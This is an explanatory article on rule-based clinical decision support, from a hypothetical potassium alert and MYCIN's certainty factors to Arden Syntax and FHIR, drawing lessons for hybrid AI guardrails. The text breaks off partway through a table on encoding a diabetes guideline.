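# What decades of rule-based clinical decision support teach about hybrid AI safeguards

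## How a clinical rule works and the three ways it can go wrong

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that uses a patient's data to give clinicians advice, reminders or warnings. Most of it runs inside the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital software that stores patient data, and most of it consists of rules. A rule is a condition and an action that people write, such as "if the patient takes drug A and has had no test B in a year, suggest test B". Researchers have put medical rules into software since the 1970s. Since the 2010s hospitals have also run learned models, which are programs whose behaviour developers fit to data instead of writing by hand. Hospitals have used written rules to decide when a model's score should trigger an alert.

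Companies that deploy language models, the programs behind chatbots, now face a related design problem. Many add guardrails, which are checks that can block, change or reroute what goes into the model or comes out of it. Some guardrails are hybrid safeguards, which combine written rules with a learned model. Hospitals have used written rules for decades, and researchers have documented how they fail. Whether those findings help people who build guardrails depends on which part of the system failed in each case. The easiest way to see the parts is to follow a single rule from the patient to the clinician.

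### One rule in six stages

A hypothetical clinical rule might show a warning when a clinician orders a drug that raises potassium for a patient whose blood potassium is 5.5 milliequivalents per litre (mEq/l) or higher. A typical level is around 4. Too much potassium in the blood, called hyperkalaemia, can trigger fatal heart rhythm disturbances. *Negligible impact of highly patient-specific decision support for potassium-increasing drug-drug interactions* (Beeler, Eschmann and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar real rule that ran for a year at the University Hospital Zurich. It monitored patients on risky drug combinations and issued a warning at 4.9 mEq/l and a stronger alert at 5.5.

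The chain starts with the patient, who has an actual blood potassium level and takes certain drugs. Software can't access either directly, so it works from the second stage, recorded data, which consists of a laboratory result with a code, value, unit and time, and a list of drug orders. The record can differ from the patient's true state before any rule runs. Red cells that burst in the sample tube leak potassium and raise the measured value. Over-the-counter painkillers may be missing from the drug list, and many of the common ones raise potassium, which is why *Management of hyperkalemia* (2025) advises clinicians to review over-the-counter drugs as well as prescriptions.

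In the third stage, the software turns records into facts that the rule can test. The potassium rule needs to know whether the latest potassium is at least 5.5 and whether the new order is for a potassium-raising drug. To check the drug, the software looks up the order's code in a value set, the list of codes that a rule treats as one concept. These lists need care because different forms of the same drug can have different effects. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of cyclosporine, an immunosuppressant whose capsules, oral solution and eye drops each have their own code in most drug databases. A list of potassium-raising drugs should include the capsules but not the eye drops, which hardly enter the bloodstream.

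"Latest potassium" also leaves choices open. A committee of pharmacologists and pharmacists wrote a set of hyperkalaemia rules for *Adverse drug events with hyperkalaemia during inpatient stays* (2014), a study that searched old hospital records for drug harm. They set the limit at 5.3, required the causes to fall within the five days before the high result, and counted a case only if the patient also had diabetes or kidney failure or was over 70. When a clinician says "warn if potassium is high", somebody still has to make each of these decisions.

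Rule evaluation, the fourth stage, is the simple part. The rule fires if both facts are true, and the same facts always produce the same result. Evaluation is harder when a fact is unknown, for instance because no one has measured the patient's potassium this week. The software can treat the unknown value as the dangerous one and warn anyway, which is called a fail-closed policy, or it can stay silent. The Zurich team chose a middle course, in which the software displayed a reminder to measure potassium if there was no current value and no test on order.

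The action comes fifth, and its severity varies. *Longitudinal study of the manifestations and mechanisms of technology-related prescribing errors* (2024) grades decision support on a scale from no support, through alerts that a prescriber can override, to a hard stop that prevents the prescription. In Zurich the action was a red bar across the top of the patient's record. It didn't interrupt anyone, and clicking it opened a window with the drug combination, the latest potassium level, two measures of kidney function and some suggested next steps.

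The last stage is the response of the clinician, who may cancel the order, request another blood test, or override the warning, which means dismissing it and proceeding. The Zurich trial shows why the analysis should not stop at stage five. Beeler and colleagues randomised hospital units so that the same software ran in all of them but displayed its messages in only one of the two groups. After potassium reached 5.5 in units that saw the alert, the next recorded event was a new potassium value in 78% of cases and the end of the drug combination in 22%. In units that did not see the alert, the figures were 73% and 27%. The reminders were meant to reduce gaps of more than three days between potassium tests. Such gaps made up 4.66% of intervals with the messages and 4.06% without them. The most likely explanation is that clinicians in both groups were already testing potassium about once a day,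 so a correct alert could add little.

### Three failures of the same rule

A specification gap is a case that the rule's writers meant to cover or exclude but did not write down correctly. Suppose they build the potassium rule's drug list from heart and kidney medicines, which include most of the drugs well known to raise potassium, and leave out trimethoprim, an antibiotic for urinary infections. Trimethoprim blocks a sodium channel in the kidney, so less potassium leaves in the urine, as *Mineralocorticoid Receptor Antagonists in Chronic Kidney Disease* (2026) explains. *Trimethoprim use for urinary tract infection and risk of adverse outcomes* (2018), a cohort study of people aged 65 and over, found a greater risk of hyperkalaemia after trimethoprim than after amoxicillin, another antibiotic. If a doctor prescribes trimethoprim to a patient whose potassium is 5.8, the software finds no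 match in the value set and gives no warning.

This is an easy mistake for experts to make. *Management of hyperkalemia* lists drugs including blood pressure drugs, heparin (a blood thinner), anti-inflammatory painkillers, penicillin G and, for patients with failing kidneys, the contrast agents used in X-ray imaging. The 2014 rules name heparin and painkillers but not trimethoprim, and the Zurich paper does the reverse. Both descriptions may be incomplete, and the projects had different purposes, but two expert groups working on the same side effect evidently started from different lists.

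An input parsing failure is an error in turning recorded data or text into the facts that a rule tests. Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, mention a potassium rule that needs a number such as 4.0 and malfunctions when the laboratory sends the words "specimen hemolyzed", meaning that the red cells burst. In the invented rule, software that cannot compare those words with 5.5 might return "false", and an unusable result would then look like a normal one. The error is more dangerous when a result is above the measuring device's range. Such results often arrive as text, with a "greater than" sign in front of the number, so a careless conversion would lose the highest values.

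Codes can cause the same trouble as values. *Measuring agreement between decision support reminders* (2014) compared a remote rule service with clinics' own reminders. The remote service recommended blood pressure checks for adults with no reading in the past year. It recognised the standard code for systolic blood pressure, but the clinics stored their readings under the code for systolic blood pressure *while sitting*, so the service treated patients with valid readings as if they had none.

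Staleness is the failure of a rule or model that was right when written but became wrong because medicine, codes, patients or software changed. Suppose the rule's drug list included trimethoprim and was complete in 2019. According to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) label, *KERENDIA (finerenone) tablets, for oral use* (2025), the kidney drug finerenone was first approved in 2021, and hyperkalaemia is the first warning listed. Once the hospital pharmacy starts to stock finerenone, the rule misses a drug it should cover, although nobody has changed the rule.

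Automatic updating only partly solves the problem. Wright and colleagues found a stop-smoking reminder whose drug list updated automatically by ingredient. The reminder stopped appearing for smokers who used a new nasal spray for dry eyes, because the spray contained the same ingredient as a stop-smoking pill. Changes to drug codes can also cause failures. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) describe how a change to a heart drug's code at a Boston hospital disabled a safety reminder for newly treated patients from 2009 to 2013. They discovered the fault during a software demonstration.

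The three types can be hard to tell apart, but it helps to imagine a careful person applying the rule by hand to the patient's chart, exactly as the rule stands in the software. If the person makes the same mistake as the software, the rule itself is at fault. That is a specification gap if the rule was always wrong, or staleness if it was once right. If the person gets the right answer, the problem is probably in the parsing.

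A fair number of real failures pass this test but fit none of the three categories. In a 2018 study, Wright and colleagues sorted 68 malfunctions from 14 American sites by cause. Under the definitions given here, 25 of them count as specification gaps. In 14 of those, an analyst built the rule differently from a sound design, and in the other 11 the design itself was faulty. Ten more malfunctions came from new codes or terms that nobody added to the rule, which is staleness. Six involved new or changed values, such as a switch from pounds to kilograms, and could count as staleness or parsing. That leaves 27, or about two in five. Defects in the EHR software caused ten of these, and botched moves between computer environments caused seven. The rest included failed outside services, mismatched alert text and rules that staff switched on or off by mistake. Hospitals volunteered most of the cases,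 so the shares are a rough guide at best, but they do show that better-written rules would not have prevented every failure.

### How often a warning is right

Even a rule with no malfunction at all makes errors, and four measures describe them. Sensitivity is the share of true cases in which the alert fires. Specificity is the share of non-cases in which it stays silent. A clinician with an alert on the screen needs a different number, the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of alerts that are correct. It depends on sensitivity, on specificity and on prevalence, the share of patients who are true cases:

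PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The numerator is the number of correct alerts, and the denominator is the number of all alerts. When true cases are rare, false alerts can far outnumber correct ones. Eschmann, Beeler and colleagues (2017), in *Developing strategies for predicting hyperkalemia in potassium-increasing drug-drug interactions*, counted 132 episodes of hyperkalaemia among 8,413 risky drug combinations, a prevalence of about 1.6%. Suppose an alert had a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% each. Out of 10,000 such combinations, some 157 would lead to hyperkalaemia, and the alert would catch 141 of them. It would also fire for 984 combinations that would not lead to hyperkalaemia. The PPV would be 141 out of 1,125, or 12.5%, so seven alerts in eight would be false. At a prevalence of 20%, the same alert would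 have a PPV of 69%.

The real strategies did worse than this. Warning at every risky combination had a PPV of 1.79%. Taking the patient's baseline potassium into account raised it to 3.02%, and adding further patient details raised it only to 3.10%. Waiting helped more. Software that kept monitoring the current potassium during treatment reached 8.25%, or 9.34% with the extra details. The timing of the alert therefore mattered more than how much patient information it used, though even with the best strategy more than nine in ten alerts were false.

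Learned models usually produce a score instead of a yes or a no. Researchers often grade the score by its AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the model scores a random true case above a random non-case. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. AUROC measures only ranking, so it does not change with how common the condition is or with the score at which a hospital sets its alert. A model with an AUROC of 0.9 can therefore trigger alerts that are usually wrong. This became a practical concern with the models that hospitals adopted to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

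### Rules alone, and two kinds of hybrid

The potassium rule as described so far uses rules alone. People wrote all of it, and fixed lookups supply its facts. Most clinical decision support works this way. *Towards effective clinical decision support systems* (Hak, Guimarães and Santos, 2022) reviewed 52 systems from 2000 to 2020. Rule-based modules were the most common approach, used in 21 systems, closely followed by written clinical guidelines and algorithmic logic. Many systems used several approaches at once. Two systems used neural networks, a kind of learned model. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Decision-Making* (Alnattah, Jajroudi and colleagues, 2025) still describes rule-based support as among the most mature and widely adopted uses of AI in clinical work.

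A different arrangement applies a hand-set threshold to a learned score. A model trained on past patients would estimate the chance that this patient's potassium will pass 5.5 in the next two days, and a written rule would alert the doctor if the estimate exceeds 10%. The people who run the system now choose that threshold instead of writing the rule's medical condition, and their choice determines most of the consequences.

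Eschmann and colleagues came close to this design, but calculated their cut-offs with Youden's J, a formula that picks the threshold where sensitivity plus specificity is highest. The formula gives equal weight to a percentage point of either. At a prevalence of 1.6%, though, an extra point of sensitivity catches between one and two more cases per 10,000 combinations, while an extra point of specificity avoids about 98 false alerts. Someone still has to make a medical judgement about whether that is a good trade-off.

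In the remaining arrangement, a language model extracts facts from free text, and written rules act on those facts. For example, a nurse's note might mention that the patient has been taking a relative's spironolactone, a water tablet that raises potassium and is missing from the coded drug list. A language model can extract this fact, but it can also misread "stopped spironolactone last week" and report that the patient still takes it.

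*From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail for mental-health chatbots built on this plan. Its rules use sixteen facts about a conversation. A language model supplies fifteen, and a text search supplies the other, which is whether the reply contains the American emergency or crisis number. The team checked the rules on all 393,216 valid combinations of facts, a stronger assurance than hospital rules normally get. The check covers only rule evaluation, however. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that if the model misreads the conversation, the software will apply the rules correctly to the wrong facts.

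Some evidence suggests that extraction fails more often than the decision logic. In *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events*, Trujillo, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for errors with epinephrine (adrenaline) in 300 ambulance charts of children in cardiac arrest. A language model extracted weights, doses and times, and fixed code compared them with limits such as ten times the recommended dose. Extraction failed in 22 charts, which led to missed events, and in six more the model invented doses or added them up wrongly. Faulty decision logic accounted for six errors. The study covered only one drug and 300 charts, but this imbalance would be expected when experts have reviewed the code line by line and nobody can review the model that way.

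Only the thresholded score and the rules over extracted facts are hybrids. Most of the evidence from hospitals concerns rules alone, so its lessons apply to hybrid safeguards by analogy, and the analogy is closer at some stages than at others. People write the conditions in every arrangement, and they forget cases and neglect updates in much the same way whatever supplies the facts. The analogy is weaker for the human response, because a chatbot guardrail commonly replaces a reply with no clinician present to override it. It is weakest for extraction. A lookup that lacks a blood pressure code misses it every time until someone adds the code. A language model may extract the right fact from one sentence but the wrong fact from a paraphrase of it, and nobody can fix that by adding an entry to a list.

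## MYCIN and the first medical expert systems, 1972 to 1987

Researchers at Stanford University began developing MYCIN, the best-known early medical rule system, in 1972 to advise on antibiotics. The program displayed questions about the patient and the doctor typed the answers, so it did not have to extract facts from text.

The MYCIN project addressed a real problem in how doctors prescribed antibiotics. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of a 1984 book edited by the project's leaders, Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe, cites a 1972 study of a community hospital in which expert reviewers judged 13% of antibiotic treatments rational and 66% clearly irrational. The Stanford team first planned a program that would monitor prescriptions and warn about bad ones, much as hospital alerts do now. It would have needed data from separate computers in the pharmacy, the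 clinical laboratory and the bacteriology laboratory. A consultation program needed the same expert knowledge of antibiotics, but it let the team put off linking the computers because doctors would type in the data. Relying on doctors to enter data later became one of the main obstacles to using MYCIN on a ward.

### Working back from a goal

A doctor who treats a suspected infection has to decide whether it needs treatment, which organisms might be causing it, which drugs act against them, and which of those suits the patient. Because a laboratory usually needs a day or two to identify an organism and a very sick patient can't wait that long, much of the skill is in guessing well from partial evidence.

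MYCIN's guesses came from if-then rules, which AI researchers called production rules. Most of them carried a number for the strength of the conclusion. Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe (1975), in *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program*, give an example that amounts to this:

> If the infection is a primary bacteraemia (a type of bloodstream infection), and the culture came from a normally sterile part of the body, and the organism probably entered through the gut, then there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that the organism is *Bacteroides*.

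The program had about 200 rules at that point and at least 450 in its final form. It applied them by backward chaining, starting from a goal and working back to the data. If the goal was to identify the organism, the program retrieved every rule that drew a conclusion about identity and checked its conditions. A condition that it could not yet settle, such as where the organism entered the body, became a new goal with its own list of rules. When it had no rules left to try or their answer was too weak, the program prompted the doctor for the information. For laboratory results, it prompted the doctor before trying the rules. It tried every relevant rule instead of stopping at the first success, since most rules supplied only partial evidence.

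In Davis and colleagues' sample consultation, the patient is a 55-year-old man with bacteria in his blood. The doctor answers that the organism probably entered through the gut, and rates the certainty of that answer 6 out of 10. When a rule required several conditions to hold together, MYCIN took the certainty of the least certain one and multiplied it by the rule's own number. The *Bacteroides* rule would therefore contribute 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. The program ignored any rule whose conditions scored 0.2 or less.

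After 45 questions the program listed six possible organisms. It then asked how sick the patient was, whether he had drug allergies and what he weighed, and recommended gentamicin to cover five of the organisms and clindamycin to cover *Bacteroides*. When the doctor rejected clindamycin, it offered chloramphenicol and gentamicin instead. The program selected drugs mainly through specialised procedures. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the 1984 book, choosing drugs involves many comparisons between options, and MYCIN's rule format was poorly suited to those.

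MYCIN was designed to be cautious. *The Structure of the MYCIN System* reproduces a consultation in which the printed advice covers both very likely organisms and less likely ones that would change the choice of drug. Szolovits and Pauker later explained in *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited* that this was reasonable because the risk of leaving a serious infection untreated usually far outweighs the risk of the treatment. The policy resembles failing closed. It also meant that MYCIN never had to find the single right diagnosis, so its arithmetic was much less critical than it might have been.

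### Certainty factors

MYCIN's rules gave graded evidence instead of a plain true or false, so the program needed a way to add the evidence up. Its numbers, called certainty factors, ran from −1 to 1. A certainty factor represents how far some evidence should change a person's belief in a conclusion, and not how probable the conclusion is. When two rules with positive factors X and Y support the same conclusion, the combined factor is:

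CF = X + Y × (1 − X)

If the first rule has factor X and the second has factor Y, the second rule closes a fraction Y of the gap between X and 1. With factors of 0.5 and 0.9, the result is 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95. The order of the rules doesn't affect the result, which never exceeds 1.

The combined factor approaches 1 quickly, however. Ten rules with a factor of only 0.3 each give 0.97. Contrary evidence caused more trouble. The first version of the program added up the evidence for and against a conclusion separately, then subtracted one total from the other. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter of the 1984 book, gives an example in which eight or nine rules brought the support to 0.999 and a single opposing rule had a factor of 0.8. The difference was 0.199, just below the 0.2 cut-off, so one rule could cancel all the others. This occasionally led MYCIN to wrong conclusions.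 Around 1977 the team changed the formula to divide the difference by one minus the smaller total, which gives about 0.99 in the same case. The fault lay in how the program combined the rules, and it could occur even when every medical rule was correct. It was not a specification gap, an input parsing failure or staleness.

A deeper objection concerned independence. MYCIN's designers had offered the scheme as an alternative to probability theory, but Adams (1976), in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, showed that a substantial part of it was equivalent to probability theory plus some unstated assumptions. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) added that the original definition of a certainty factor was inconsistent with the functions used to combine certainty factors. Heckerman, in *The Certainty-Factor Model*, makes the hidden assumption explicit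 by showing that the formula for two supporting rules holds if the two pieces of evidence are independent of each other among cases where the conclusion is true, and also among cases where it is false.

In Heckerman's example, a listener hears on the radio, on television and from a newspaper that the Chernobyl disaster killed thousands of people. If each report has a certainty factor of 0.5, the formula gives a combined factor of 0.875. It gives the same result even if all three reports came from one source, although the listener then has only one piece of evidence and should stay at 0.5.

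Medical evidence overlaps in the same way. A high fever and a high white cell count both indicate how severe an infection is. The MYCIN group deliberately wrote overlapping rules so that the program could still reach a conclusion when one result was missing. *Major Lessons from This Work* acknowledges that when all the results were present, nothing in the program stopped it from counting the same evidence several times. The rule writers had to compensate by hand, for example by combining related findings into a single rule or adjusting the numbers. This weakened one of the main attractions of rules, that an expert could write each one without thinking about the rest.

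Adams also showed that certainty factors could rank diagnoses wrongly. Suppose the evidence raises the probability of one disease from 80% to 90% and of another from 20% to 80%. The first disease is still more probable, but it has the lower certainty factor, 0.5 compared with 0.75, because the factor measures the change in probability.

MYCIN performed well in spite of all this. Adams thought this was probably because its chains of reasoning were short and its hypotheses simple. It also helped that the program treated for a group of the most likely organisms, so their exact order seldom mattered. Shortliffe had made several of the same criticisms in an internal memo in January 1976, before Adams's paper appeared. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, the group kept the model mainly because the program's decisions were already good. Some members also preferred it to a sounder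 method that would have required experts to supply two or more numbers for every rule.

The experts gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas* in burned patients because it is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. That is sensible medicine, but nobody who reads such a rule can tell how much of its single number reflects the likelihood of the infection and how much reflects the danger of missing it. A hand-set threshold on a learned model's score obscures the same judgement.

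### Ten cases of meningitis

The group tested MYCIN's advice three times. The last and best test, which Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) report in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, concerned meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases from the records of a county hospital. The selection was deliberate: at most three cases could be viral, and there had to be at least one viral, one tuberculous, one fungal and one bacterial case. (The group's later summary calls the cases randomly selected, which does not match this description.)

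Each case had ten prescriptions. One came from MYCIN, one was the treatment the patient had received, and the other eight came from five infectious disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow in the specialty, a resident and a medical student. These eight people worked from the written summary that supplied MYCIN's input, and they could use textbooks and take as long as they liked. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged the prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a computer. A prescription counted as acceptable if the judge considered it equivalent to their own choice or a reasonable alternative.

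| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (out of 80) | Cases acceptable to most judges (out of 10) | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialists, average of five | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0 or 1 each |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

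MYCIN had the highest share of acceptable ratings, but it beat the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80. Yu and colleagues found a significant difference among the ten prescribers as a whole but reported no separate test of MYCIN against the specialists, so the safest reading is that its advice was about as good as theirs. The actual treatment also missed no treatable organism, but the county hospital's doctors did this by prescribing several broad-spectrum drugs. In six of the ten cases, they gave two or three drugs where one or none would have been enough.

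The low scores all round also illustrate that a rule can only be as settled as the medical opinion behind it. Expert judges rejected more than a third of the specialists' prescriptions, and similar disagreements explain the cases in which MYCIN failed to win majority approval. In one case MYCIN chose penicillin alone. Four judges had done the same, while the other four wanted a second drug until the laboratory had identified the organism.

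Everyone in the study started from a finished summary, so it tested MYCIN's rules and their output but not the collection of facts. It could not show whether a busy doctor would consult the program, enter the right data or follow its advice, and it did not measure any effect on patients. Yu and colleagues listed acceptability, patient care, cost and legal questions for later work.

When MYCIN collected facts, it checked the spelling of each answer and whether it was on the list of permitted values, but it did not catch every medically impossible answer. The computer scientist John McCarthy once entered that a culture from a male patient had come from amniotic fluid, the fluid around a fetus, and the program accepted it.

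### Why MYCIN never reached the wards

The group had always intended to test the program on hospital wards, but never did. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, also from the 1984 book, gives the reasons, most of which have little to do with the quality of the advice. A doctor who wanted help had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to some 50 or 60 questions. Many of the answers were laboratory results already stored on other Stanford computers. MYCIN ran on a shared research machine, and when it was busy a consultation could take 30 minutes or even an hour. Doctors also couldn't enter an important fact until the program reached the relevant question.

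Demand was also doubtful. Studies showed that doctors prescribed antibiotics badly, but most doctors seemed satisfied with their choices. The researchers also faced obstacles of their own. Two of the project's infectious disease experts were leaving Stanford, money for extending the rules was hard to find, and the computer scientists had become more interested in the flaws of MYCIN's design than in installing it. The program was fully working, and the group could have tried it in a clinic with little extra effort. Because they didn't, its failure with doctors is a plausible prediction by its builders rather than an observed result.

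The rules also needed constant upkeep. *Major Lessons from This Work* says the group appointed one person as "czar" of the rules to keep them consistent, because it had no tools for reconciling experts who thought in different terms. Attempts to let experts maintain the rules without a programmer's help mostly failed. Yu and colleagues had counted frequent updating among the program's strengths, but active work stopped in late 1978. Within five years the rules were badly out of date, mainly because a new generation of antibiotics, the third-generation cephalosporins, had changed the treatment of several common infections.

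### What ONCOCIN changed

The group's next clinical program, ONCOCIN, was designed around the clinic's daily routine. It helped doctors manage chemotherapy for patients in experimental treatment plans, and the Stanford oncology clinic began using it in May 1981. Choosing this subject spared the team several of MYCIN's difficulties. Each plan already had a detailed written protocol, so the team did not have to get every rule by interviewing experts. The designers also deliberately avoided inexact reasoning, which certainty factors had been meant to handle.

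Doctors in the clinic had always filled in a paper flow sheet at each visit. ONCOCIN put the same form on a screen, with a 21-key pad for entering data. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* reports that doctors spent 5 to 7 minutes at the terminal instead of filling in the paper form. They could complete the form in any order and leave most of it blank, since the program required only the white cell count, the platelet count and details of any recent radiotherapy. While they typed, a second program worked out the treatment, so the recommendation was usually ready when they finished.

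Even this careful design annoyed people at first. The program interrupted data entry with extra questions, so the team moved them to a later part of the form and made them optional. It also required a justification whenever a doctor changed a dose, even if the only reason was a more convenient pill size. The team then asked its cancer specialists what range of dose changes was insignificant for each drug, and the program stopped requiring a justification for changes within that range. The most popular addition was a printer that produced the doctor's progress note. It had nothing to do with advice, but it saved doctors the time needed to dictate the note.

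ONCOCIN shows that doctors would use a rule system that fitted their routine, at least in one clinic where the developers were nearby and a data manager was available. In 1984 it still covered only a few protocols, and its developers described it as an exception to the clinic's daily routine.

### Surface behaviour and reasons

By then the MYCIN group had made broad claims for rules. Because the medical knowledge was separate from the code that reasoned with it, an expert could add or change a rule without reprogramming anything. Davis and colleagues wrote that a new rule could be "added to the pot". This separation also made explanations possible. A doctor who typed WHY in reply to a question saw the rule that would use the answer, and a second WHY showed the goal behind that rule. Typing HOW showed the rules that had established a fact. Physicians the group surveyed in 1980 rated the ability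 to explain advice as the most important requirement for such a program.

Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, asked why few if any programs were advising doctors after decades of promises. They argued that rules record what experts do but not why they do it. For example, a potassium rule that lists trimethoprim doesn't include how the drug raises potassium, so it can't cover a new drug that works the same way until somebody adds that drug's name.

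Their second argument was that as a system grows to cover more of medicine, new rules interfere with old ones in ways that are hard to predict or repair. Rules interact even though they look self-contained, so the author has to anticipate how each one will behave alongside every other, and 450 rules already make about 101,000 pairs. Schwartz and colleagues noted that rule systems had succeeded mostly outside medicine, in jobs such as finding faults in telephone lines, where the subject was narrow and a missed fault did less harm than a missed diagnosis. In medicine, such systems had worked in a few small areas, such as interpreting lung function tests.

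The MYCIN group had already conceded much of the first point. A tutoring program built on MYCIN's rules had shown that rules good enough to advise doctors were not good enough to teach students, contrary to what the group had assumed. *Major Lessons from This Work* explains that a single rule often compresses several steps of cause and effect, which leaves students with a scattered collection of facts. The group declined to publish the rules because it thought they made little sense outside the program. So MYCIN's explanations accurately recorded which rules had fired, but they did not always give doctors the medical justification for a rule.

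This is consistent with the meningitis results, because rules without reasons can still give excellent advice on the cases their authors had in mind. The danger is that the rules can't adapt to unusual cases or changed circumstances, as a person who knows the mechanism can.

Schwartz and colleagues' preferred remedy was to give programs a model of how diseases cause their effects. If a patient's reported blood loss was too small to account for the anaemia, such a program would look for another source of bleeding or a laboratory error. They acknowledged that detailed causal reasoning was impractically slow on the computers of the time. In the 1990s, Szolovits himself was less hopeful. He and Pauker judged it impractical to reason from first principles about every combination of diseases and treatments, because much of medicine was still too poorly understood and existing models needed more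 detail than a clinic could supply. They now thought that perhaps the greatest limitation was that programs could not easily get patients' data and their advice did not reach doctors during ordinary work, a problem the Stanford team had put off in the early 1970s.

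## Turning written guidelines into executable rules, 1989 to 2026

Doctors had to type patient facts into MYCIN. By the late 1980s, a few hospitals stored enough laboratory and pharmacy data for rules to run without manual entry, but each hospital wrote its rules in its own format and could not use another's. In 1989, researchers met at the Arden Homestead conference centre to draft a common format. Health Level Seven (HL7), the leading international body for health data standards, later adopted the result, Arden Syntax. Several commercial EHR systems support it, according to *A national clinical decision support infrastructure*.

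### A module and its curly braces

Arden Syntax breaks medical knowledge into medical logic modules, each of which holds the logic for one decision. The hypothetical potassium rule would look roughly like this, with most of the record-keeping lines removed:

```
maintenance:
   title: High potassium and a new potassium-raising drug;;
library:
   purpose: Warn the prescriber about hyperkalaemia;;
knowledge:
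   type: data_driven;;
   data:
      new_drug  := event {new order, class = "K_RAISING"};
      potassium := read last {lab result, code = "CHEM_0417"};;
   evoke:
      new_drug;;
   logic:
      if potassium >= 5.5 then conclude true;
      else conclude false;
      endif;;
   action:
      write "Latest potassium: " || potassium || " mEq/l";;
end:
```

The maintenance and library parts help people manage and find the module. *Knowledge-Based Query Construction Using the CDSS Knowledge Base for Efficient Evidence Retrieval* explains that the working parts are four slots in the knowledge section. The data slot fetches the facts, the evoke slot names the event that starts the module, the logic slot tests the facts, and the action slot holds the message. If nobody has measured the patient's potassium, the comparison in the logic slot is neither true nor false, so the software runs the "else"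 line and gives no warning.

Arden Syntax standardizes everything outside the curly braces but does not define what goes inside them, so each hospital writes a query there in the terms of its own database. A second hospital that receives this module has to find out what its own laboratory calls potassium and which of its drug codes belong in the class. *Retrospective checking of compliance with practice guidelines for acute stroke care* describes this "curly braces problem" as one of the things Arden Syntax is famous for. Hospitals can share the comparison with 5.5, which is unlikely to go wrong, but they have to rebuild the drug list and the laboratory lookup, where trimethoprim gets left out and codes fail to match.

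Sharing rules was hard even within one organisation. *A study of diverse clinical decision support rule authoring environments* (Zhou, Karipineni and colleagues, 2012) examined ten separate rule editors at Partners HealthCare, a Boston hospital group. The editors held at least 7,500 rules for reminders and drug safety, most of them in local vocabularies. About 2,300 of the drug rules worked only in the outpatient record, and someone had to copy them by hand before other systems could use them. One set of rules might identify diabetic patients by their laboratory values and another by the diagnoses on their problem list. Dose rules for kidney disease and for old age were in different editors, so when a drug had both kinds of rule, staff had to decide which to apply to an elderly patient with failing kidneys. Zhou and colleagues wanted a single editor with standard codes, but expected that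 each system would still need its data mapped.

### Whole guidelines and shared data

A module makes one decision, whereas a guideline often describes months of care, such as starting a drug, waiting, testing again, and then raising the dose or switching. In the 1990s researchers designed formats for such sequences. Two of them, PROforma and the Guideline Interchange Format (GLIF), describe networks of decisions and actions that happen one after another or in parallel. *Evaluation of PROforma as a language for implementing medical guidelines* calls these task networks. By 2003 there were at least six such formats. For *Comparing computer-interpretable guideline models*, published that year, their creators encoded parts of the same two guidelines to see how the formats differed.

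These formats handled time and sequence better than Arden Syntax did, but they still had to get facts from local records. GLIF's developers later built a tool that generates the database queries for a particular hospital, according to *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development* (Altammami, Ares-Rufo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 47 studies. The hospital could then use the guideline's code unchanged, but someone still had to describe how the hospital's records were laid out.

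More recent standards try to make the data itself uniform. Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR), another HL7 standard, defines common record types such as Patient, Condition and Observation. Clinical Quality Language (CQL) expresses rules over those records. *LLM-in-the-Loop execution of clinical quality language* gives the example of checking whether a patient has a diabetes code, a prescription for insulin or a particular blood sugar result. Software translates the CQL into an intermediate form that any compatible engine can run. CDS Hooks specifies how an EHR calls an outside service at set moments, such as when a doctor is about to sign an order. Many hospitals can therefore share one copy of a rule on one server.

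The World Health Organization (WHO) uses the same standards in its SMART Guidelines, which it publishes in layers, from ordinary text through data dictionaries and decision tables to code. Altammami and colleagues describe a 2021 project that automatically generated FHIR specifications from WHO's data dictionaries for family planning and sexually transmitted infections.

With FHIR, a hospital maps its potassium test to a standard code once instead of once in every module. This saves work, but the mapping can still be wrong, and a standard can contain several codes that fit. The reminder service that missed blood pressures taken "while sitting" failed in this way. CQL also works only on structured data, so it can't use a fact that appears only in a nurse's note. *Implementing Taiwan National Health Insurance Quality Indicators as Clinical Quality Language* reports that evidence of validated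 use in working hospital systems is still limited.

### What "poor control" leaves open

None of these languages can settle what a guideline means. Suppose a diabetes guideline advises doctors to "consider a second drug in patients with poor control". The usual measure of control is HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over two to three months. Before a computer can apply the advice, an encoder has to make at least seven decisions:

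| Decision | One reasonable choice | Another reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|
| Who has diabetes? | Patients with the diagnosis on their problem list | Patients with two high blood sugar results |
| What measures control? | HbA1c | Home glucose readings |
| What counts as poor? | Above 7% | Above 9% |
| How recent must the result be? | Three months | One year |
| What if there is no result? | Treat control as poor | Stay silent |
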